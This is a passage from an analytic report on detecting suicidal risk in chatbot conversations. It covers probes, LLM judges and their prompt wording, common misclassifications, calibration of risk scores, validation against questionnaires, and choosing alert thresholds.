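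Developers can also look for signs of distress in the numbers a language model produces as it processes text through a stack of layers. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each layer's numbers in turn. They found that information about self-harm became clearest in the last 3–7% of the layers. A chatbot company could in principle score messages this way with little extra computation, since the chatbot has to process them anyway. However, a successful probe shows only that the information is there, not that the chatbot uses it in its reply.

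An LLM judge needs no training examples, because the developer describes in writing what to flag. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a judge made by Verily, the health company where most of them work. On 1,800 invented messages, it caught 99.0% of the crises and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the other messages. OpenAI's general moderation model caught only 41.9% of the crises and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other messages.

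Much of that gap comes from the definition of a crisis, which included neglect, psychosis and eating disorders. A general moderation model is not designed to find all of these. On a second set of messages, which focused on suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's model caught 88.2% of crises and Verily's filter caught 98.2%. The filter's false-alarm rate was also higher on this set, at 14.1% compared with 0.8% on the first. The harmless messages in the first set were about things like appointments, insurance and lab results, so they could not show how the filter would treat a message from a grieving widow.

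### How wording moves the boundary

The wording of an LLM judge's instructions can greatly shift the boundary between ordinary sadness and crisis. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) tells an LLM to act as an "ultra-sensitive" mental health professional and to classify any ambiguous text as suicidal. Its list of warning signs includes tiredness, pressure at school, questions about the meaning of life, and offers to help other people, which might hide the writer's own pain. Only "purely positive" messages count as safe, so the instruction, read literally, would flag neutral messages such as a request for a recipe.

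Stamatis and colleagues wrote the other instruction for the judge that reviews Ash's stored conversations. It begins with the risks of flagging too much and too little. False alarms are "deeply harmful" because users who only want support feel misunderstood and lose trust, but people with suicidal thoughts often speak indirectly, and missing them can be disastrous. The judge must therefore determine what an ambiguous sentence refers to. "I can't do this anymore" may be about a job or a marriage, and it does not justify a flag unless something else suggests that the writer means life itself. Hopelessness alone does not justify one either, unless the user sees death as the way out.

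The Ash instruction also lists things not to flag, including obvious exaggeration, suicidal thoughts that are clearly over, philosophical questions about existence, and fear of dying from an illness. If a conversation is still ambiguous, the judge should lean towards flagging it when there is a worrying pattern and against flagging it otherwise.

A third instruction, from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), is narrower still. It counts only explicit statements of present or future intent, desire or plans, along with signs such as access to means. It excludes figures of speech, past intent, other people's troubles and documents that the user has pasted in. Going by the written rules, the three judges should treat these invented messages differently:

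| Message | "Ultra-sensitive" agent | Ash judge | *Delusional Spirals* judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This job is killing me, I'm so done." | Flag | No flag | No flag |
| "If anyone here needs to talk, message me." | Flag | No flag | No flag |
| "I was suicidal at nineteen, but that's long over." | Flag | No flag | No flag |
| "I wish I were dead." | Flag | Depends on context | Flag |
| The message about the neighbour and the dog | Flag | Probably flag | Probably no flag |

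The Ash instruction is unclear about the fourth message. It places a present wish to be dead at "Level 2", but the judge has to answer 0 or 1, and the instruction doesn't specify which one Level 2 should get. Under the same instruction, a user who has such a wish but firmly denies any intention to act and is seeking help usually needs no flag. That user would have answered yes to the first question on the Columbia scale.

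Relying on denials is risky. Song and colleagues cite research in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their last conversations. Most people who deny such thoughts are probably telling the truth, so a denial is still some evidence, but it is weaker than the phrase "strong protective factor" in the Ash instruction implies.

Song and colleagues measured what wording does. They wrote two more instructions, one "conservative" and one for a balanced "expert", and gave all three to GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini. One test used Reddit posts, half from a forum about suicide and half from a general forum for teenagers. The other used 1,605 posts in which an LLM had expressed suicidal thoughts only indirectly. The false-alarm rates below follow from the recall and F1 scores they report:

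| Model and instruction | Suicidal Reddit posts caught | Other Reddit posts wrongly flagged | Indirect posts caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, ultra-sensitive | 99.98% | 82% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5, conservative | 89.9% | 15% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5, expert | 84.8% | 14% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ultra-sensitive | 99.7% | 54% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, conservative | 93.4% | 7% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, expert | 90.5% | 6% | 94.0% |

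With the ultra-sensitive wording, GPT-5 missed almost nobody, but it flagged four out of five posts from the teenagers' forum. GPT-4o-mini produced far fewer false alarms with the same wording. A company that replaces the model behind its judge therefore has to retest the judge, even if the instruction stays the same.

One rule in the "expert" instruction may explain some of GPT-5's misses. Under this rule, the judge should normally decide that a post is not suicidal if the writer mentions any support or way of coping, such as friends, therapy or hope for the future. Among the veterans Saulnier and colleagues studied, signs like these were not associated with fewer suicides.

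Even with ordinary instructions, LLM judges tend to flag too much. *aipsy-judge* found that its three judges more often flagged messages a psychologist would not have flagged than missed ones the psychologist would have. Chhetri and colleagues found the opposite when they asked an LLM specifically about suicidal thoughts. In their sample, it made 2 false alarms but missed 29 of the 65 posts that annotators considered suicidal. The sample contained a larger share of unflagged posts than the full collection, and adjusting for this raises the LLM's recall from 55% to about 73%. Many of the missed posts were short or indirect.

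### Several readers and a vote

Voting can reduce the influence of any one judge's quirks. In the system that Song and colleagues built, BERT reads every post first. If the post is short and BERT is almost certain either way, its verdict stands. That settled about two-thirds of the Reddit test posts without the cost of an LLM. The remaining posts go to the three LLM agents, each of which votes "suicidal" or "not suicidal", with BERT as the tie-breaker. (Three such votes can't tie, so BERT's exact role is unclear.)

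In an alternative second stage, an LLM fills in a short form recording whether the post contains suicidal intent, a plan, a metaphor or a farewell, and whether the distress is low, medium or high. Simple statistical models turn the answers into a probability, which the system averages with BERT's. The form records distress and danger separately, so a reviewer can see, for example, that the detector found a farewell but no stated intent.

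| System | Suicidal Reddit posts caught | Other Reddit posts wrongly flagged | Indirect posts caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT alone | 96.7% | 2% | 88.5% |
| BERT, then LLM agents | 98.7% | 4% | 99.9% |
| BERT, then form | 98.1% | 2% | 99.4% |

On Reddit, BERT alone did almost as well as the two-stage systems. The big gain was on indirect posts, but that test set contains no harmless ones, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. These results therefore can't show whether the systems distinguish a veiled wish to die from ordinary sadness. Song and colleagues labelled the Reddit posts by forum, so a comforting reply on the suicide forum counts as suicidal, and a suicidal post on the teenagers' forum counts as harmless. BERT may have learned partly to recognise the forums.

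*CRADLE Bench* offers a better test of voting, because clinicians labelled its 600 posts one by one. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each labelled the posts, and the majority decided. The vote matched the clinicians' labels exactly on 84.5% of posts, compared with 82.2% for the best single model. The gain is small, partly because the three models often agree, including when they are wrong. Gemini also returned no usable answer for 14 posts because a filter for prohibited content blocked them. A company that uses a general-purpose model as a detector needs a fallback for blocked messages, which may include the most serious ones.

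Running the same judge several times, as the Ash team does, shows how much its verdict on a borderline conversation varies from run to run. But repetition can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time, such as reading a private code as nonsense.

### The errors that recur

Exaggeration is the most familiar cause of false alarms. "I'm dead, she actually replied to my email" expresses amusement or surprise, but a crude detector will flag the word "dead". Some people use the slang word "unalive" instead of "kill", so a detector without that word in its vocabulary may miss a serious statement, and one that always flags it will flag jokes. Chhetri and colleagues list metaphor and humour among the main sources of error in their labels, but do not count them separately.

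Sadness itself is also hard to classify. Wang and colleagues report that six LLMs correctly labelled between 42% and 80% of chat segments that express loneliness or despair without a wish to die. DeepSeek-V3 did best, at 80%, but recognised only 45% of suicide attempts. DeepSeek-R1 recognised 82% of the attempts but only half of the segments that express loneliness or despair alone. Both models had an overall accuracy of about 75%, so a company that compared only overall scores would not see that they misclassify different people.

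Grieving people write sentences that fit the rules for suicidal thinking almost word for word. Song and colleagues' ultra-sensitive instruction lists a recent loss as a warning sign, so it would flag nearly every mourner. The Ash instruction does not mention bereavement, but it describes "I can't live without them" as usually expressing dependence on someone, not a wish to die. That reading is sensible when the other person is alive. But the widow is already living without Tom, so if she writes it about him, she should be asked what she means. None of these studies measured how often detectors wrongly flag mourners, which is a serious gap because many mourners are likely to confide in a chatbot.

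Fiction is difficult because it can use the same words as a real confession. A user might write, "In chapter nine, Mara writes her goodbye letter. Make it sadder." The user is probably a novelist, but some people describe their own feelings through a character. Song lyrics pose a related problem, and the *Delusional Spirals* instruction lists first-person lyrics about suicide as an example of what not to count. That rule suits researchers who want to count explicit statements, but it can miss people in danger who quote songs.

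Anthropic made the opposite choice for Claude.ai, where the classifier behind the helpline banner is meant to flag fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm as well as possible suicidal ideation. Anthropic separately tests Claude's replies to ambiguous requests, which include fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress. It has published results for Claude's responses to clearly dangerous and clearly harmless requests, but no error rates for the classifier. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the banners appear to novelists, or how often the classifier misses someone writing about themselves.

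Detectors also confuse the past with the present. "I was suicidal at nineteen, and now I coach a football team" describes a recovery. The clinicians who labelled *CRADLE Bench* marked 31% of its test labels as past events, so these are common, at least on the forums the posts came from. In one post, the writer describes trouble with medication and briefly mentions once moving back in with their parents for fear of harming themselves. The clinicians labelled it "no crisis" because the writer reported no intent or behaviour. GPT-5 and Claude both labelled it as past self-harm.

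Clinicians also have trouble labelling past self-harm and past suicidal thoughts. In one early round, their agreement (kappa) was about zero for past cases but above 0.8 for ongoing ones. That round probably had too few past cases for a reliable figure.

Some apparent errors of this kind come from differing definitions. *CRADLE Bench* reports that GPT-5 labelled some passive ideation as active. But the benchmark's "passive" category covers everything up to thoughts of a method without intent, while clinicians usually call any thought of killing oneself active. One disputed post came from a teenager who had lost their home and wrote, about suicide, "I don't know if I'll do it". GPT-5's "active" label was defensible under the usual clinical definition.

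Worry about someone else also causes false alarms. A user who writes, "My sister says she doesn't want to be alive any more. What do I text back?" may be safe, but the sister may not be. Like Chhetri and colleagues, *CRADLE Bench* counts such messages as negatives, which is correct if the task is to identify suicidal writers. But a chatbot should still give this user crisis resources, so its detector would do better with a separate label for danger to someone else than with a plain "no crisis".

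Indirect language causes the most worrying misses. *InvisibleBench* (2025) gave four chatbots 17 scenarios about caregiving. On average, they recognised 36.9% of direct statements, such as wanting to die, and 13.8% of masked ones, such as not knowing "how much longer". The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, recognised 58.3% and 31.2% respectively. These are provisional scores from an LLM judge, the models are no longer current, and the results for direct statements are far lower than in other studies. The gap between direct and masked statements is more believable than the exact percentages, because all four models showed it.

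The hardest case is a code that only one person uses, like the Ash user's shapes and colours. No word list could contain it, and a classifier would not have learned it from more training on other people's messages. Only a system that had read the user's explanation could interpret the later messages.

### What the conversation's history adds

Wang and colleagues measured the value of context by showing models only the suspicious message from each chat. GPT-5's F1, averaged over six risk categories, fell from 72.0 to 69.2. The best model in that test, Seed-OSS-36B, fell from 77.3 to 71.3. Qwen3-32B, an open model they had trained on these chats, fell further, from 84.2 to 74.9. Context may matter more than these averages suggest for the people who need help most. When the researchers revealed each conversation gradually, the models recognised harmless chats after reading only the first 30%,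 but they did not reliably recognise suicide attempts until they had seen most of the conversation, so a detector that reads only the opening messages would miss many of these cases.

Context from earlier conversations is harder to use well. Someone who was in danger in March may be fine in June, and a detector that keeps counting the earlier danger could treat every later complaint as a crisis. The Ash judge receives summaries of a user's earlier sessions, but it is instructed to use them only to interpret what the user says now, and the current session must justify the flag. Applied strictly, this rule protects people who have recovered, but it could also lead the judge to overlook a session written entirely in a private code.

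In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short, factual notes about earlier statements that bear on a user's safety. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time, uses them only when relevant to a serious concern, and does not use them for general personalisation of ChatGPT. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

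OpenAI tested these updates on difficult cases it had designed to resemble high-risk situations. Within a single long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. Across separate conversations, they improved by 39% and 52% respectively on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests also measured how safely ChatGPT replied, which is only indirect evidence of whether it detected danger.

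In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary can make ChatGPT more cautious in later conversations, and the user may never learn why.

OpenAI also checked whether the summaries made ordinary chats worse, and found that responses were broadly comparable with or without them and that users had no meaningful preference. That is reassuring about ordinary chats, but OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate. False alarms are most likely to hurt people who have said something dark before and are now safe. Suppose the widow told ChatGPT one night in spring that she wanted to be with Tom, and asks in summer how to close his bank account. She is probably dealing with ordinary paperwork, but a model that has read a note about the earlier conversation might conclude that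 she is putting her affairs in order. Testing the summaries on such users would show much more about false alarms than testing them on everyday chats.

### Language, dialect and age

Most detectors are trained on English, and a model that is fluent in another language may still not recognise distress in it. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts from Lebanon's national suicide helpline, where callers speak Levantine Arabic. Operators had recorded answers to the Columbia scale during the calls, and the researchers counted a call as high risk if the caller had thought about a method, had some intention of acting, or had a plan.

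The test set had 18 high-risk calls. A large model specialised in Arabic found none of them at first, and 12 after the researchers trained it on other calls from the helpline. A general-purpose model trained on English translations of the same calls found 16. That four-call difference is weak evidence for translating everything into English, because the two models differ in more than language. Translation also left 29 of 438 transcripts malformed or incomplete. The rise from none to 12 is stronger evidence that a detector needs training examples from the people it will serve. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect in Chinese, where training on the group chats raised the F1 of a small open model, Llama 3 8B, from 32.5 to 79.2.

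Ma and colleagues also found that the best models had more trouble recognising a wish to be dead or general thoughts of suicide than recognising methods, intentions and plans. This matters for chatbots because users may mention such a wish long before they describe a plan, if they ever do.

There is much less evidence on age. Nelson and colleagues included texting shorthand and slang in their invented messages but did not report results by age. All the non-suicidal posts in Song and colleagues' data came from a forum for teenagers, so BERT may have learned to treat talk of school and teenage slang as signs of safety. It could then miss a suicidal teenager who writes like everyone else on the forum. Song and colleagues' ultra-sensitive instruction would make the opposite error and flag many healthy teenagers, because it lists academic pressure and nervousness about asking someone out as possible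 signs of suicide risk.

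## Making a risk score mean what it says

Suppose a detector scores the widow's message about being with Tom again at 30% and the message about the neighbour and the dog at 60%. If the second writer is in more danger, the detector has ranked the two messages correctly. For the 60% to be accurate as a probability, six in ten messages with that score must come from people in danger. A correct ranking doesn't guarantee this, because halving every score would change the probabilities but keep the same ranking.

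Researchers usually measure ranking with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the Lebanese helpline study, Ma and colleagues used the probability that a model would answer "yes" rather than "no" as its risk score. The best Arabic model had an AUC of 0.91 and the best English model 0.93, so they ranked calls about equally well. But when each model gave its more likely answer, the English one caught four more of the 18 high-risk calls. A lower threshold for the Arabic model might have closed much of the gap.

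Ranking is enough for a team that only has time to read the 200 highest-scoring conversations each day, but a company needs calibrated probabilities to know how likely a flagged user is to be in danger.

### Reliability curves and average error

To check calibration, a developer groups labelled messages by score and draws a reliability curve, which plots each group's average score on the horizontal axis and its share of real crises on the vertical axis. If the detector is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high, and points above it mean they are too low.

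These invented results cover 10,000 messages:

| Average score | Messages | Real crises | Observed rate | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 9,900 | 10 | 0.1% | 0 points |
| 50% | 80 | 8 | 10% | 40 points |
| 90% | 20 | 5 | 25% | 65 points |

The most common summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of messages in each group. Here it is 0.45 percentage points, because 99% of the messages have no gap. The company could truthfully report an error of less than half a percentage point, but a reviewer who opened the messages scored at 90% would find that only one in four involved a crisis.

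Grouping the messages into ten equal batches does not help, because the top batch would mix the 100 high-scoring messages with 900 ordinary ones and have a gap of only about 4.5 points. The maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst group, does show the 65-point gap, but it is based on 20 messages. With 5 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%. Labeling many more high-scoring messages would narrow that range.

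*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of LLMs used as content moderators, shows that an average calibration error can be misleading. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall calibration error but missed more harmful items than any other model. Llama-3.1-8B flagged too much. Its calibration error was 0.030 on harmful items, where its confidence was justified, and 0.730 on harmless ones.

### Correcting a score for rarity

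Developers often train detectors on equal numbers of crises and non-crises, because a model trained on one crisis in a thousand examples has little to learn from. Igiraneza and colleagues point out that if a text contains no information about its class, a classifier's score for it will be the share of positive cases in the training data. A detector trained on a balanced set would therefore give such a message a score of 50%, however rare crises are in real use.

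The correction follows from Bayes' rule in its odds form. A score's likelihood ratio is how much more often crises receive that score than non-crises do:

odds in training = likelihood ratio × training odds

odds in deployment = likelihood ratio × deployment odds

Dividing the second line by the first removes the likelihood ratio and leaves the correction:

corrected odds = score's odds × (deployment odds / training odds)

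Take a detector that was trained on half crises and half non-crises and gives a message a score of 90%. The score's odds are 9 to 1 and the training odds are 1 to 1. If one message in 1,000 is a crisis in deployment, the deployment odds are 1 to 999. The corrected odds are 9 to 999, which is a probability of about 0.9%. Other scores change as follows:

| Score from balanced training | Corrected probability at 1 in 1,000 |
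|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 91% |

A crisis is more than five times as likely at a score of 99.9% as at 99%. A system that rounded scores to whole percentages would show 99.9% and 99.99% as 100%, although the corrected probabilities are 50% and 91%. The correction keeps messages ranked in the same order, so it does not help the detector find more crises.

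The correction assumes that the scores were calibrated on the training mix and that only the proportion of crises has changed since. Crises and non-crises must each still receive the same spread of scores as they did in training. This often fails for non-crises. A developer may have taken the non-crisis training examples from other internet forums, as Song and colleagues did with a forum for teenagers, while most of a chatbot's traffic consists of recipes, spreadsheets and homework.

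In the example, crises are nine times as likely as non-crises to score 90%. If the chatbot's non-crisis messages reach that score only a tenth as often as the forum's did, the likelihood ratio is 90 and the true probability is 8.3%. If the chatbot attracts so many mourners and novelists that its non-crisis messages reach that score three times as often as the forum's did, the ratio is 3 and the true probability is 0.3%, but the formula gives 0.9% in both cases.

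Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, measured what happens when the text changes in kind. They trained four small language models to label posts as normal, depression, anxiety or stress, then tested them on Reddit comments and tweets:

| Test text | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Posts like those in training | 0.98–0.99 | 0.06 |
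| Reddit comments | 0.64–0.70 | 0.20–0.23 |
| Tweets | 0.60–0.61 | 0.50–0.54 |

Prevalence also differed between the sources, but that difference did not explain the change. After adjustment for prevalence, the models still predicted depression, anxiety and stress on Reddit at only 11% to 29% of the original rate.

Some of this apparent failure may be correct behaviour. The Reddit comments and tweets had labels for emotions, not illnesses, and Pall and Yadav counted sadness as depression, so a model that did not classify a sad tweet as depression was marked wrong. They found similar drops with other groupings of the labels, but each grouping still counted sadness as a sign of a mental health condition. The tests show that the models' probabilities did not carry over to these labels, but they are weaker evidence that the models had lost the ability to recognise depression.

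### How well language models state their own confidence

If an LLM returns only a label, the developer has no score to correct. To get one, the developer can prompt the model for a confidence rating, use the probability it assigned to the words of its answer, or run it several times and count how often the answers agree.

Language models' stated confidence tends to be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average across a range of tasks. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had eight LLMs rate texts for 14 qualities, including emotion and politeness, and counted a rating as correct if it was close enough to the human one. GPT-5-mini's ratings followed the human ranking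 best, with a correlation of 0.605, but the calibration error of its stated confidence was 0.466.

Agreement between repeated runs was an even worse guide to GPT-5-mini's accuracy, with an error of 0.654 on a smaller sample. The word probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave the lowest error in the main test, 0.180, even though its ratings correlated with the human ones at only 0.427. A company that picked its model by ranking alone would not have chosen the one with the most trustworthy probabilities.

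*Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with repeated runs on mental-health material. In Scotland, 111 people spoke for a minute or two about life in lockdown and filled in the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale on the same day. Three small open LLMs each estimated every person's scores from the transcript three times. For two of the models, agreement between runs was at least 0.89, where 1 is perfect, but the estimates' correlation with the questionnaire scores was only 0.38 to 0.56. The third model's agreement fell below 0.4 when speech-recognition software got about a tenth of the words wrong.

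Disagreement between repeated runs of a model can still pick out borderline cases. When Lyu and colleagues ran an LLM judge three times on 294 mental-health conversations, its final verdict changed on 10.2% of them. A company could have a person review those conversations.

Studies of suicide risk itself report less about probabilities. *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2025) tested several LLMs on posts from a Reddit suicide forum and found that most errors were between neighbouring severity levels. Mistral's model showed "strong ordinal calibration" but classified fewer posts correctly than Claude and GPT. *Towards Cross-Task Suicide Risk Detection via Speech LLM* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports better-calibrated confidence from a model that assesses recordings of adolescents' speech. Neither study used ordinary chatbot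 traffic, so a company cannot rely on their results to calibrate its own chatbot's risk scores.

### Recalibrating on local messages

A developer with labelled messages from the actual product can fit a correction without assuming how those messages differ from the training data. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of a score's odds by a fixed number. If that number is 2, a score of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1). But a score of 50% stays at 50%, so temperature scaling cannot correct a yes-or-no score for how rare crises are. Platt scaling can, because it also adds a constant. The prevalence correction is equivalent to changing only that constant. A third method, isotonic regression, allows any pattern in which a higher raw score never gets a lower probability, but it needs more data.

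A small labelled sample can improve calibration a lot when the categories are common. Pall and Yadav applied temperature scaling to their models using 286 tweets or 625 Reddit comments, and cut the average calibration error from 0.364 to 0.044. Scaling barely changed how the models ranked the posts, so it did little to help them tell the posts apart. When Pall and Yadav used the same posts for further training instead, the AUC rose by 0.216 on average, though they trained each model only once. Retraining is therefore a better use of the labels if a detector ranks new text badly.

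Low calibration error can also come from scores that contain almost no information. A detector that gave every message the true average rate would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling messages apart. Wang, Deng and Yang found that Platt scaling often cut the error from above 0.4 to below 0.03 by moving nearly all confidence scores close to the average. They prefer temperature scaling because it keeps the scores further apart, but in their results for two open models it had a higher calibration error than Platt scaling and a higher Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome. If a model's confidence is only weakly related to whether it is right, its calibrated scores should be close together.

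A simple random sample would contain too few crises. If one message in 1,000 involves a crisis, clinicians would expect to find only five in a sample of 5,000. It is more efficient to label a larger share of the high-scoring messages, record each message's chance of selection, and weight the results to match the full traffic.

Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, used this approach in a study of Ash. Their classifiers looked for therapy techniques in Ash's replies rather than distress, but some of those techniques were also rare. Training gave rare techniques extra weight, so the average score for grounding exercises was 27.8%, although only 8.5% of conversation segments contained one. The team recalibrated the scores on a weighted sample of 4,549 segments and checked the result on segments it had held back. The average for grounding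 exercises fell to 8.3%. Without the held-back segments, the team would not have found that the correction failed for experiential techniques such as imagery and metaphor, where the recalibrated average was 25.0% and the observed rate was 15.6%.

The low end of the scale is the hardest to check. Ash's safety classifiers flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions in the same study, and clinicians confirmed all 76. The clinicians also checked 1,200 random sessions for missed crises and found none. With a sample of that size, the classifiers could still have missed about 17 sessions in the whole set, a substantial number compared with the 76 they flagged.

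### Different users and changing products

A risk score can be accurate on average but wrong for each group of users. Suppose 1,000 messages from adults and 1,000 from teenagers all score 10%, and 20 of the adults' messages and 180 of the teenagers' are real crises. Overall, 200 of the 2,000 messages are crises, which matches the score. But the actual rates are 2% for adults and 18% for teenagers, so the score is five times too high for adults and much too low for teenagers. A separate reliability curve for each group would show this.

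Companies should check scores by language and treatment status as well as by age. People already in therapy may routinely talk about past suicidal thoughts, which could make their scores too high, but they may also be at greater risk than other users. Only labelled cases from that group can show which effect is larger. Small groups will have very few crises, so companies may have to combine several months of data or report that they don't know whether the scores are accurate for those groups.

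Recalibration cannot fix a detector that poorly ranks people within one group. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) cites a model trained on White Facebook users' posts. Its estimates correlated with depression scores at 0.39 among White users and 0.13 among Black users. Adjusting the estimates for Black users would bring their average closer to the correct value but would barely help the model identify who was depressed.

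Calibration also becomes outdated when the rate of crises changes. If crises rise from one message in 1,000 to two and nothing else changes, the corrected probability for a raw score of 90% rises from 0.9% to 1.8%. Changing the model can shift the whole scale. *DS@GT at eRisk 2025* (2025) describes LLMs estimating depression scores, on a scale up to 63, for simulated people. GPT-4o's estimates averaged about 11, Gemini's 22 and Claude's 28, so a threshold of 20 set for one of these models would make little sense for another.

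*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that providers update models without notice, and that results can vary between runs even at a temperature setting of 0, which is meant to remove randomness. A developer can detect a model update by regularly rescoring a fixed set of messages. Clinicians have to label new messages to detect a change in how users write, for example after the company adds voice chat or a crisis banner.

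### Comparing chats with questionnaires

Even a perfectly calibrated score predicts only how a message would be labeled. If clinicians label the test messages by reading them, a score of 10% means that they would judge one in ten such messages to be a crisis, not that one in ten of the writers is suicidal. To check the scores against something other than the clinicians' judgment, the company can ask consenting users to fill in a validated questionnaire and compare their answers with the detector's scores.

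Two studies from 2026 did this for depression. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the US, the UK and Canada who also completed the PHQ-8, the PHQ-9 without its suicide question. Tieleman and colleagues, who work for Ash's maker, fine-tuned an LLM to estimate PHQ-9 scores from users' first week of conversation with Ash. Both studies used the standard cut-off of 10:

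| | ChatGPT histories | Ash conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| People in the study | 766 | 3,953 |
| Share scoring 10 or more | 25% | 82% |
| AUC | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity | 49% | 92% |
| Specificity | 68% | 64% |
| Precision | 34% | 91% |

The 68% follows from the precision and sensitivity that Sehgal and colleagues report. They rightly call their result insufficient for screening, since a flag raised the chance that a user had a score of 10 or more only from 25% to 34%. People at or above the cut-off had more conversations about mental health (5.7% against 3.1%) and used ChatGPT more between 11 pm and 5 am (14.2% of conversations against 9.7%), but the groups overlapped too much for these habits to identify individuals.

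The Ash model ranked people much better, probably in part because users tell a therapy app about their mood and sleep, while ChatGPT histories are full of emails and computer code. The methods also differed. The best ChatGPT predictor counted words in categories such as pronouns and anxiety, so a fine-tuned LLM might do better on the same histories.

The 91% precision is less impressive than it looks. About 80% of the 422 people in the Ash test group scored 10 or more, so flagging everyone would have given a precision of about 80%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would fall to about 47% among the ChatGPT users and to 22% in a population where 10% score 10 or more.

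The Ash model also pulled its estimates towards the middle of the scale. It placed only 1 of the 29 people with minimal symptoms in the right band and estimated a score of 10 or more for 10 of them. It rated only 51 of the 127 people with severe symptoms as severe. If the app used these estimates without correction, it would overstate the distress of people who are doing fairly well and understate it for many who are very unwell. However, *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) argues that calibration can make a judge with a steady bias usable if it ranks people well, which is roughly the Ash model's situation.

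Questionnaire answers contain mistakes too. Tieleman and colleagues had an LLM compare 750 transcripts with the users' answers, and it found that 10.1% of the transcripts directly contradicted the overall score. Among users with minimal scores, 33.3% did. For example, someone might tick "not at all" for sleep problems and then tell Ash about lying awake. The PHQ-8 also covers only two weeks, while a ChatGPT history can go back months, so many of the conversations that Sehgal and colleagues analysed may describe a period when the person felt quite different.

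Neither study tested whether a score indicates suicidal thoughts. The PHQ-8 has no question about them, and the Ash model estimated only the PHQ-9 total, although 60.6% of the Ash users gave a positive answer to item 9. A company could compare its detector's scores with users' answers to item 9, or preferably with their results on the ASQ or the Columbia screener. The company would need to include users with low scores and have help ready for anyone who reports being in danger.

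The chatbot might be able to ask the PHQ-9 questions itself. In *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), 132 adults in the UK and China completed the questionnaire both on a form and with a chatbot. Agreement between the two totals was 0.91, where 1 is perfect, and 45% of people got exactly the same score. This is good evidence that a chatbot can measure the total score, but totals can agree closely even if some people answer the suicide question differently on the form and with the chatbot.

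## Choosing thresholds: the costs of false alarms and misses

Even when a system estimates the probability of a crisis accurately, someone has to decide how high that probability must be before the system shows a banner or alerts a relative. That decision depends on how much harm false alarms and misses each cause.

### The rule for acting

Let *p* be the probability that a user is in crisis. Call the harm of acting on a false alarm *F*, and the harm of failing to act in a real crisis *M*. If the system acts, it does harm only when there is no crisis, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Acting is better when doing nothing would cost more:

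p × M > (1 − p) × F

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Someone has to judge how many needless helpline banners would be as bad as one missed crisis, but nobody has to put a price on a life. If a company judges a miss to be 1,000 times as bad as a needless banner, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If it judges a miss to be 20 times as bad as a needless call to a relative, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%.

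A threshold of 0.1% would show the banner on relatively few messages, even though OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of all messages show signs of suicidal thinking. A few messages with high probabilities raise that average, while the vast majority, such as those about recipes or spreadsheets, have probabilities close to zero.

*M* is easy to overestimate because it should include only the harm that the action would have prevented, and many people who see a helpline number never call it. If a missed crisis is 1,000 times as bad as a needless banner, but the banner would help only one in ten people in crisis, then withholding the banner from someone in crisis is on average 100 times as bad as showing a needless one, and the threshold rises to about 1%. An action that helps more people should have a lower threshold, even if it is somewhat more intrusive.

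Any threshold also implies, by the same rule, a judgement about how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. A company that acts only above 50% treats the two as equally bad. According to the complaint against OpenAI that PPC Land reported, 23 of the teenager's messages scored above 90%. If those scores were calibrated, doing nothing was right only if a false alarm was more than nine times as harmful as a miss.

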